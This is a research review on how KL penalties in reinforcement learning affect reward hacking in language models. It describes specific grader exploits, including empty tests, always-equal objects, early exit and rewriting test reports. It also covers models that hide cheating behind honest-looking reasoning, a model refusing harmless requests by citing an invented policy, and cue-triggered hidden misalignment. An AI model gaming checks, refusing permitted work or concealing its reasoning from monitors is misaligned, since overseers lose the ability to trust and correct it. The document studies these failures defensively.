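These penalties were weaker than they may appear, because GRPO rescales the scores. In a group with two kinds of answer, the better-scoring kind ends up ahead by about 2 units or more, whatever the original grades. With a gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, so even an exploit that began at one in a million would take over. The sweep shows that the small values people commonly try can make no visible difference. But every value it tested was in the range where the formula predicts hacking, so it doesn't show what β = 1 would have done. Under GRPO, comparable restraint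 requires at least double the values of β in the tables above.

The sweep did not include the judges that reason before grading, although these led to the stranger exploit. Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and then add a note praising its own refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay on good habits, claiming that the platform banned essays. gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by another model, the trained Llama scored 89.6%, ahead of several far stronger systems.

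A developer might well choose β by training at several values and using a stronger judge to pick the best model, but someone also has to read the answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this method would have selected the cheating model.

### A penalty that stopped the cheating and most of the learning

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* where an ordinary KL penalty did suppress an exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The flawed grader let the model define its own test function and gave full marks if that function ran without an error, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution.

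They trained the model under a system prompt that described it as a programmer, then tested it under that prompt and three others: the model's default, a generic "helpful" prompt, and one that forbade cheating. The table shows results under the training prompt and averages over all four prompts.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Accuracy, average | Cheating, average |
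|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with the proposed alternative | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

Without a penalty, the model cheated in 54% of its answers even under the prompt that forbade it. The KL penalty stopped the cheating completely, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6.3 points for plain GRPO under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues report only one value of β, so a weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain in accuracy.

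A penalty of 0.05 seems too small to have worked. Even with a reward gap of 1, the formula multiplies the exploit's odds by the same 485 million, so any exploit that began with a probability above about two in a billion should have ended up more likely than not. The most likely explanation is that the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that it never found the exploit during the run. Against the judges, a model could probably improve its grade in small steps from answers it already gave, so a penalty could not stop it by preventing a single discovery.

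If that is right, the same β could fail in a longer run. The test described earlier, which starts by training a copy of the model on a few examples of the exploit, would show whether β was only delaying the exploit's discovery.

#### Penalising change under a different prompt

The alternative comes from Zhao and colleagues' theory of why learned behaviour spreads. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless a system prompt gives it another role, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, learned behaviour tended to spread more widely when the training prompt kept the model close to its default persona. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between distance from the default persona and how much the behaviour stayed confined to the training prompt averaged 0.72.

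Their method, *persona-preserving regularisation*, lets the model change freely under the training prompt. It also has the model answer questions under the default prompt, and penalises divergence from the reference model only on those answers. With the same weight of 0.05, this kept the full accuracy gain and almost eliminated cheating.

The cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, even though nothing penalised it there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the exploit in one context made the model less likely to sample it in the other, so the reward had little cheating to reinforce. Their supervised experiments show what may happen when the suppression doesn't carry over. They trained Qwen3-4B directly on examples of reward hacking, and with the new penalty it cheated in 74% of answers under the training prompt but only 11% under the others. Without the penalty, it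 cheated in about 69% of answers in both cases.

If the model finds the exploit, this penalty is likely to confine it to the training prompt, much as a KL penalty on alignment data protects general behaviour without constraining behaviour on the task. If a developer then deploys the model under that same prompt, the exploit would carry over, and tests under other prompts would mostly miss it. The method is promising when the exploit is hard to find, but when the exploit is common, it can't replace a KL penalty (with coefficient β) on the task prompts.

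### How the code estimates the penalty

Two runs with the same β can apply quite different penalties, depending on how the code estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the two usual estimators, K1 and K3. K1 is the difference in log-probability described earlier, taken token by token. K3 is s − 1 − log s, where s is the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's.

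Both estimates give the right KL divergence on average, but the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, depends on where the programmer puts the estimate. Subtracting it from the reward treats it as part of the score. Adding it to the loss makes the software differentiate the estimate itself, without accounting for how changing the model also changes which answers it samples.

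| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, even though the developer believes it does. The loss pushes down the probability of each sampled answer, but because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel and leave only noise. No value of β restrains the model, and a larger β adds more noise.

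GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss. The estimator's average gradient there is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped, calculated token by token. This divergence penalizes the model mainly for abandoning the reference model's answers and only weakly for adopting a new one, which is the opposite of what is needed to contain a rare exploit.

In the first worked example, suppose a single token decides between the honest report and the lie. If p is the lie's starting probability and q its final one, the reward and the swapped penalty balance when q(1 − q) = β(q − p). The lie then settles at about 90% for β = 0.1, 80% for β = 0.2 and 50% for β = 0.5. Even β = 1 leaves it at 3%. With the intended penalty, the lie settled at 13% for β = 0.2 and 0.7% for β = 0.5.

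*A Comedy of Estimators* tested the KL penalty on maths problems with a reliable answer checker, so its results show how much the penalty impairs honest learning, but not how well it restrains exploits. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B did 6% better in relative terms on maths with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% better on science questions outside its training. The same comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B showed gains of 16% and 4%. Raising β lowered performance in both models. When the samples came from an outdated copy of the model, as often happens in large runs, a small penalty of 0.005 helped keep training stable, which is a reason to use one even when nobody suspects an exploit.

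Adding the KL estimate to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports gains of up to 6 percentage points on competition maths from an algorithm with a corrected KL objective, though the algorithm also included other changes. A developer should choose the estimator before tuning β, and shouldn't copy a β value from a project whose code places the penalty elsewhere.

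### What distance to penalise

KL divergence is only one way to measure how far a model has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead, and for comparing the states the policies reach as well as the actions they take at each step.

Their argument rests on a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's behaviour, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations. Then

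true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1. If the bracket is positive, the true reward must have risen. The result also suggests how strong to make the penalty. If the developer subtracts λ · √χ² from the proxy reward, λ should equal that reward's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). This is 0.6 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8, and about 0.3 for 0.95. A developer could estimate the correlation by having people grade a sample of the reference model's answers.

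The χ² penalty is much harsher on behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. In the example of the lie, √χ² equals (q − p)/√(p(1 − p)), so going from 0.1% to 100% incurs a penalty of about 32λ. If λ is above roughly 0.03, that penalty exceeds the 1 unit of reward the lie earns, and the lie stays at 0.1%. For an honest solution that starts at 10% and has failure as its only alternative, the threshold is 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the model would therefore learn the honest solution but not the lie. A KL penalty strong enough to hold the lie to 1% would let the honest solution rise only to 53%. However, a χ² penalty restrains an honest solution as much as an equally rare exploit, so it doesn't help on very hard problems.

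In an experiment with a chat model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Without a penalty, the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best χ² penalty, so the choice between the two penalties made little practical difference.

The second change matters for longer tasks. An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step. This looks like a tiny change in behaviour, but over time it could leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in that simulation, in thousands (higher is better).

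| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, even at its best setting. The occupancy penalties achieved most of the possible improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general guarantee like theirs.

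For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the choice between KL and χ² remains. The two kinds differ once a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this but did not test it on language models. Their method needs a second network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate the occupancy divergence. They also picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer can't normally see.

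The booking assistant that learned to talk users out of booking shows why the distinction could matter. Each reply was mild, so a penalty on its wording might have had little effect. But more conversations ended with no booking and no mention of the error, and a developer can count those even without an occupancy penalty.

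## How a KL penalty can hide cheating from the written reasoning

A KL penalty too weak to stop an exploit can still change what the model writes about it. Many models reason in text before they answer, and developers can read that reasoning, or have a second model read it, to catch cheating that would be hard to spot in the answer alone. In two 2026 studies, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that models trained with a KL penalty kept cheating while their written reasoning described an honest attempt.

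### Three loopholes and an instruction not to use them

Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) tried to reproduce this result with open models.

The experiment used competition programming problems, excluding any that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, and left three loopholes in the grading. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report so that failures appeared as passes. The system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. Passing the tests, honestly or through a loophole, earned 4 points, and putting the reasoning inside the right tags earned 1.

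They trained four models, Olmo with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion, at β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to cheat at most of these settings. Olmo-7B did not learn to cheat when β was 0, and one Olmo-32B run learned to cheat and then stopped. In a wider sweep on Olmo-32B, a lower β led to faster cheating. Zhao and colleagues had completely prevented cheating with a β of 0.05, probably because their model never found the exploit. Here the prompt described the exploits, so the models didn't have to find them by luck.

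The KL penalty had a surprising effect on the written reasoning. Without it, Olmo-32B reasoned about the loophole and then used it. At β = 0.02, the model mostly wrote as if it were solving the problem and then submitted code that cheated. Olmo-7B's reasoning was also much less faithful at the higher β, even though its system prompt stressed that the reasoning must match the output.

In June, the same three researchers published a follow-up through UK AISI, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning.) They used another language model to judge each reply, counting it as unfaithful if its reasoning and code disagreed about cheating, in either direction. Across three training runs of Olmo-32B with different random seeds, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single comparison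 on Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

### Why honest-looking reasoning can be cheaper

The tests score only the code, but the KL penalty also applies to the reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the reward comes at the end of the answer and each token receives a penalty of about β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The UK AISI team argue that this penalty acts as a small hidden reward on every token of the reasoning, even when the developer has decided not to score the reasoning.

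Adding up the tokens gives one cost for the reasoning c and another for the code o:

β · log[π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)] + β · log[π(o | x, c)/π₀(o | x, c)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model almost always reasons honestly, and after honest reasoning it cheats in 1 of 10,000 replies. In 1 of 100,000 replies it reasons about using a loophole, and then it cheats half the time. The table shows the average KL penalty per reply, in reward points at β = 0.02, for a model that has learned to cheat every time, either after honest reasoning or after reasoning about a loophole.

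| How the model cheats | Cost of the reasoning | Cost of the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After honest-looking reasoning | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| After reasoning about the loophole | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Both penalties are tiny compared with the 4 points for passing, so they don't stop the cheating. But both ways of cheating earn the same 4 points, so the 0.06 difference between the penalties is enough to favour the honest-looking reasoning. At the KL-regularised optimum, hidden cheating stays 20 times as common as open cheating for any β above zero, because that was their ratio in the reference model.

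The direction of the effect therefore depends on how often the reference model reasons about using a loophole. If it did so once in 1,000 replies, open cheating would incur a smaller penalty than hidden cheating. A prompt that forbids the loopholes probably makes such reasoning rarer.

The way the code estimates the penalty could strengthen the effect. GRPO implementations usually penalize the model mainly for abandoning what the reference model normally writes, which on very hard problems is many pages of honest attempts.

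#### When the exploit needs no written reasoning

If a model has to work out an exploit in writing, it can't earn the 4 points with honest-looking reasoning. The UK AISI team expect the reward to outweigh the KL penalty then and keep the reasoning faithful. The danger comes from exploits that the model can produce without working them out in writing first.

Such exploits seem to be common. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known exploits and had them answer without reasoning first. They could almost always come up with the exploit, though the researchers note that safety training would usually keep them from using it.

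A reader found something similar in a model that Golechha and colleagues had released. With its reasoning deleted, the model still cheated in 20 out of 20 samples. It could no longer make a decent attempt at the problem itself, but it carried out the cheat correctly.

The UK AISI team also measured the KL divergence separately on reasoning and code. Divergence on the reasoning was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one that rewarded faithfulness. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it's weak evidence, because reasoning that reads like the reference model's will have a low divergence whatever the reason for the similarity. The KL penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, so a developer watching the training curves could easily dismiss it as too small to matter.

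### Two remedies

A developer could drop the penalty, but then the model's writing might drift until people can no longer read it. The UK AISI team tried two alternatives on Olmo-32B.

In the first test, applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Based on the numbers in the table, the drop should have been larger. With the reasoning exempt, the penalty is 0.01 for open cheating and 0.18 for hidden cheating, so it should clearly favour open cheating. The remaining half suggests that something besides the direct penalty on the reasoning tokens also contributes to unfaithful reasoning.

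One possible explanation is that the effect of a penalty on the output may spill over into the reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which penalising a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. The same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, so a KL penalty on the code might affect the reasoning in a similar way. The UK AISI experiments don't test this.

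The other remedy kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost entirely faithful, as expected from the table, since the 0.5-point deduction is about eight times the 0.06 that favoured hiding. The model kept cheating because it still earned 3.5 points for a hidden cheat and the full 4 for an open one.

This success calls for some caution because the same judge set the penalty and measured the result. A judge's opinion of the reasoning is itself a gameable reward, so a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming easier for anyone else to monitor. The higher divergence on the reasoning tokens shows that the text changed, but not that the new text reveals everything relevant. The researchers acknowledge the risk of gaming and say they are unsure how serious it is.

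*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a similar reward. It adds a cue to the prompt that pushes the model toward a particular answer. The model earns 4 points if it gives that answer and its reasoning openly cites the cue, and loses 2 if it does only one of these. This rewards the model for following the cue as well as for admitting it, so a developer would need to be careful about using such a reward where following the cue is harmful.

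### Open cheaters misbehaved more elsewhere

On tests of broader misalignment, the UK AISI team found that models that cheated openly in their reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models that hid it. They suggest that a model that reasons about cheating may absorb the idea more deeply, while one that cheats without reasoning about it may only have memorised three tricks.

The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain this by itself. It keeps a model closer to its well-behaved starting point, but the model trained with both the KL penalty and the faithfulness penalty also had a high misalignment rate. The difference therefore seems to depend on the reasoning, or on something that changes along with it.

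A lower misalignment score could partly be a measurement problem. Golechha and colleagues warned in March that a model that has learned to leave its motives out of its reasoning may also be harder to catch in a misalignment test. In that case, the score would fall only because the model had become less candid.

The March results were also uneven. Most of the misalignment came from two tests, one on disrupting monitoring and the other on framing a colleague. Olmo-32B without a penalty framed the colleague in 27% of cases but averaged only 6.4% across the tests. Olmo-7B averaged 4.0% at β = 0, where it hadn't learned to cheat, and 4.3% at β = 0.02, where it had. The scores are so noisy that it's too early to treat the threefold difference as a general rule, but it is a reason to test for both problems.

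A developer shouldn't conclude that hidden cheating is safer, because the model still cheats on its task, and anyone who relies on its written reasoning to catch the cheating will miss most cases.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

Qwen's reasoning was already unfaithful about 70% of the time without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause. The UK AISI team suspect that earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had given Qwen a strong habit of writing the working for an honest solution. They also consider whether the models memorised the three loopholes, which work on every problem. Memorisation could well make the reasoning unnecessary, but it doesn't by itself explain why Olmo-32B reasoned openly without a penalty.

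*Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers a broader account, in which reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text came before a high reward, whether or not the text helped to earn it. If a model writes an honest attempt and then cheats successfully, training makes both more likely. The essay's example is a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first, and 74% to 81% of the time when forced to answer immediately. On this account, the reasoning is partly a leftover from training.

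If the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, that would help explain why exempting the reasoning from the KL penalty solved only half the problem. It would also be compatible with the KL explanation, because the reward would do nothing to keep the reasoning informative, and even a weak penalty could push it back toward the reference model's usual text.

The most important rival evidence comes from Yan and Hewitt (2026, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). They trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, without a KL term, on rewards that contradicted the task. One reward favoured answers that exceeded a stated word limit, another favoured Gemini's answers over Claude's when people liked both equally, and the third favoured code that passed some tests but failed others. By the end of training, the models gamed their rewards in 87% of replies on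 average, and a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases.

Some of the models reasoned carefully about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much as it allowed. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to evaluate. Dropping the KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Unlike the UK AISI prompts, these prompts didn't describe the exploit, which may be why the models rarely mentioned it.

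Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing the exploit in advance. They gave a language model samples from the first training run along with their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again, adding the description to the prompt for half the samples but leaving it out when updating the weights. The monitor caught 85% of the cheating, up from 18%. The models still cheated 79% of the time, and the monitor raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward. A developer could still learn a lot from the description alone, since it may name the exploit before anyone finds it by hand.

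A 2025 result from Anthropic suggests that ordinary training on outcomes doesn't fix the problem either. This training made the reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence for the KL effect is strongest in Olmo-32B, which was run with three seeds, while Qwen was run with only one. Both models have 32 billion parameters, and all the runs used the same three easily memorised loopholes. The UK AISI team call their work preliminary and want it repeated with larger models and more realistic tasks. The GPT-OSS models behaved differently from both, learning to write two passages of reasoning in a row, one of which described the cheat.

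Measuring faithfulness is also difficult. For many of the March runs, Golechha and colleagues searched the reasoning for terms related to cheating. A commenter pointed out that this search would count a model that mentioned a loophole only to reject it, and would miss a model that wrote normal-looking reasoning about the problem and then cheated. The researchers agreed, and said they had used a language model as the judge for the important runs.

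One March result may count against the KL explanation. Golechha and colleagues accidentally trained some models on documents about the loopholes and also described the loopholes in the prompt. Olmo-32B cheated in these runs without mentioning it. If they used β = 0, as they did for their other models trained on such documents, the unfaithful reasoning appeared without a KL penalty.

### Whether production models face this pressure

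*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model as common in training on human preferences, while reasoning systems such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero leave the penalty out. Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. If they update it after the model has started to cheat openly, the penalty would presumably preserve the open reasoning instead of suppressing it.

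The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a related method, on-policy distillation, in which DeepSeek trains separate expert models, then uses a KL divergence to train a single model to match them on its own samples. The UK AISI team list this method among those that could put hidden pressure on reasoning. It pushes the single model toward the experts' habits, so an expert that had learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning could pass that on. The team also mention Kimi as an open model family trained with a KL-style penalty, although Lambert notes that Kimi K3 no longer uses it.

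Much less is public about the leading closed models. Some companies try to avoid training on the reasoning directly so that it stays useful for monitoring, but they can still train on it by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes. A KL penalty could have a similar effect without anyone making a mistake, so the UK AISI team argue that a company claiming not to optimise its models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty applied to that reasoning.

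## Testing whether the exploit is gone or only hidden

A model can cheat while its written reasoning describes honest work, so a developer has to judge a safeguard by what the model does. Test results also depend heavily on the prompts, because some models behave badly only when a prompt resembles the training context in which they learned the behaviour, a pattern called *conditional misalignment*.

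### Poisonous fish recipes

To show how this can happen, Dubiński and colleagues used a language model to write thousands of recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in every dish that contained fish or seafood and none in the others. A baked cod recipe, for example, called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

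To test the models, the researchers took eight open-ended questions unrelated to recipes and wrote a second version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows how often GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers to three of these pairs.

| Topic of the question | Plain version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
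| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party (a seafood dinner party) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip (a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A developer who ran only that benchmark and the plain questions would have found nothing wrong.

These three pairs are selected examples, and the rates are low. The separation was also less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several plain questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. A result of zero in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

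### Insecure code mixed with harmless chat

Safety data usually resembles the task much less than a pierogi recipe resembles a cod recipe. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat, using prompts from HH-RLHF and answers from GPT-4.1. They asked the same kind of general questions, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. That instruction is harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it.

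| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code-style prompt | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of harmless chat from 10% to 80% barely changed GPT-4o's behaviour under the code-style prompt. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers with that prompt. Other coding cues had a similar effect, including a web-application template and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

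The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", which many real users might type.

More harmless data didn't always reduce misaligned answers to individual questions. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, its rate of misaligned answers was higher at some intermediate shares of insecure code than at larger ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. A developer should therefore look at results for each question as well as the average.

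### Harmless training afterwards

A developer can also add the harmless data after the bad data instead of mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat. After all 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With the code-style prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate for plain questions.

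Few bad answers remained, roughly ten out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and they were concentrated in two of the questions. But GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 some misalignment remained after about 43,000 harmless examples.

Training on harmless data afterwards did far better than mixing, which left GPT-4o at 22.3% under the same prompt. The comparison is rough because the proportions of harmless data differed, but it suggests order matters. In a mix, the model keeps training on insecure code until the end of the run. By the same logic, safety training should work better after the developer switches off a gameable reward than while the reward still reinforces the exploit.

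Dubiński and colleagues warn about how developers interpret tests run after using either method, but don't advise giving up either one. Both often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on prompts that contain the cue, so they may still be worth using.

### How far this applies to reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues leave full reinforcement learning to future work. As in the privacy experiment, the misaligned answers were a side effect of training rather than behaviour that the training rewarded.

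The supervised results can't predict how often a model will use an exploit, but they show that a model can learn to behave badly only when a cue is present. Training on a gameable reward would probably make this pattern at least as durable on the task itself.

The spread of misalignment to unrelated questions is harder to predict under on-policy training. In a related test by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1's rate of triggered misalignment was 11.6% after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Qwen3-32B showed no such reduction.

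The most direct evidence from training on a gameable reward comes from the therapy chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its users. Williams and colleagues compare its behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue, though the model learned this one without anyone intending it.

### Hidden behaviour without any harmless data

The harmless data could be the cause, since it shows the model where to behave well. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested this by training three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply inside start and end tags, and every answer followed it. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions after training.

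| Model | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When the training prompts had no tag instruction, models trained on the same advice gave misaligned answers to 9.5% to 23.5% of plain questions. So adding the tag instruction was enough to hide almost all of the problem from a standard test. Mixing harmless medical answers into the training data made little difference. The models still gave misaligned answers to 0.2% to 0.5% of test questions without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% of those with it.

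A tester doesn't need to guess the exact cue. Rewording the tag instruction for Qwen reduced misaligned answers from 21.8% to about 11%, which is still far above the rate without any instruction. In another version, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". That cue produced 17.5% misaligned answers, and the similar cue "it quacks like a duck" produced 23.8%.

The separation was weaker for risky financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the cue. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return appear in so much general knowledge that the model can't easily separate the bad advice from it. The experiments trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

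Leaving safety data out of the mix won't necessarily make an exploit easier to see, because a distinctive system prompt or tool format may be enough to confine the bad behaviour to the task.

### When similar clean data makes the problem worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which a model learned the hidden behaviour only after clean data was added. Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no part in creating the separation is therefore too strong as a general rule.

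Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on examples of an assistant gaming the stated criteria for a task, with a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. This is a form of inoculation prompting, which means openly requesting the unwanted behaviour during training. After fine-tuning on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning.

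The researchers then kept the training set at 970 examples but replaced 80% of them with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, under a normal assistant prompt. Although the model saw only a fifth as many bad examples, its rate of misaligned answers under the grading prompt more than doubled, to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt was 4.5%.

The clean data had to resemble the bad data to have its full effect. When general instructions replaced the clean data, the rate was 9.7%. With maths word problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. Each figure is an average of three runs, each measured at its worst point in training, so the smaller differences may be noise.

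The effect was much larger in an experiment with a harmless trait. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A model trained on those lists alone never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

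Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every bad example contains both the task and the cue, training can't determine which of them goes with the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the cue settle the question. The share of the trait that appears when the cue is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)),

where n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue. The value q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data that matches the task.

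With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 bad examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding as much unrelated data leaves it at 3%. The formula doesn't explain why a large enough set of bad examples can teach the hidden behaviour by itself, as Clarke and colleagues also observed. Saxena's tag instruction changed the format of every answer, so it may have been a strong enough cue to work without clean examples for contrast.

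This complicates the case for safety data that closely resembles the task. Such data is the most likely to change behaviour on the task, but if all the safety examples share one system prompt and all the task examples share another, the model may learn to associate the exploit with the task's prompt. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such markers before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

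### Models that cheat but pass misalignment tests

A model can also cheat whenever it gets the chance and still pass a misalignment test, because it isn't broadly misaligned. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b with reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks with exploitable grading. They used no KL penalty and didn't tell the models about the loopholes.

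Both models learned to cheat by overwriting tests, hard-coding expected outputs and sometimes replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yudelson and Ivanov had designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but the dummy program did. The trained models also cheated more than the originals on several unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong engine.

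Broader tests found almost no misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard general questions stayed at around 1%. Scores were close to zero on six tests that Anthropic had used to look for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour. The one exception was a test of interfering with monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

Both models could become broadly misaligned, since they did so after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks without changing their general character. They caution that nearly all the tasks involved software and that a longer or better-tuned run might have had wider effects. A commenter asked whether they had tried prompts like those used in training, because conditional misalignment might appear only with such prompts.

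The cheating was common even though the misalignment scores showed no problem, so a developer who wants to know whether an exploit is gone has to test for the exploit itself.

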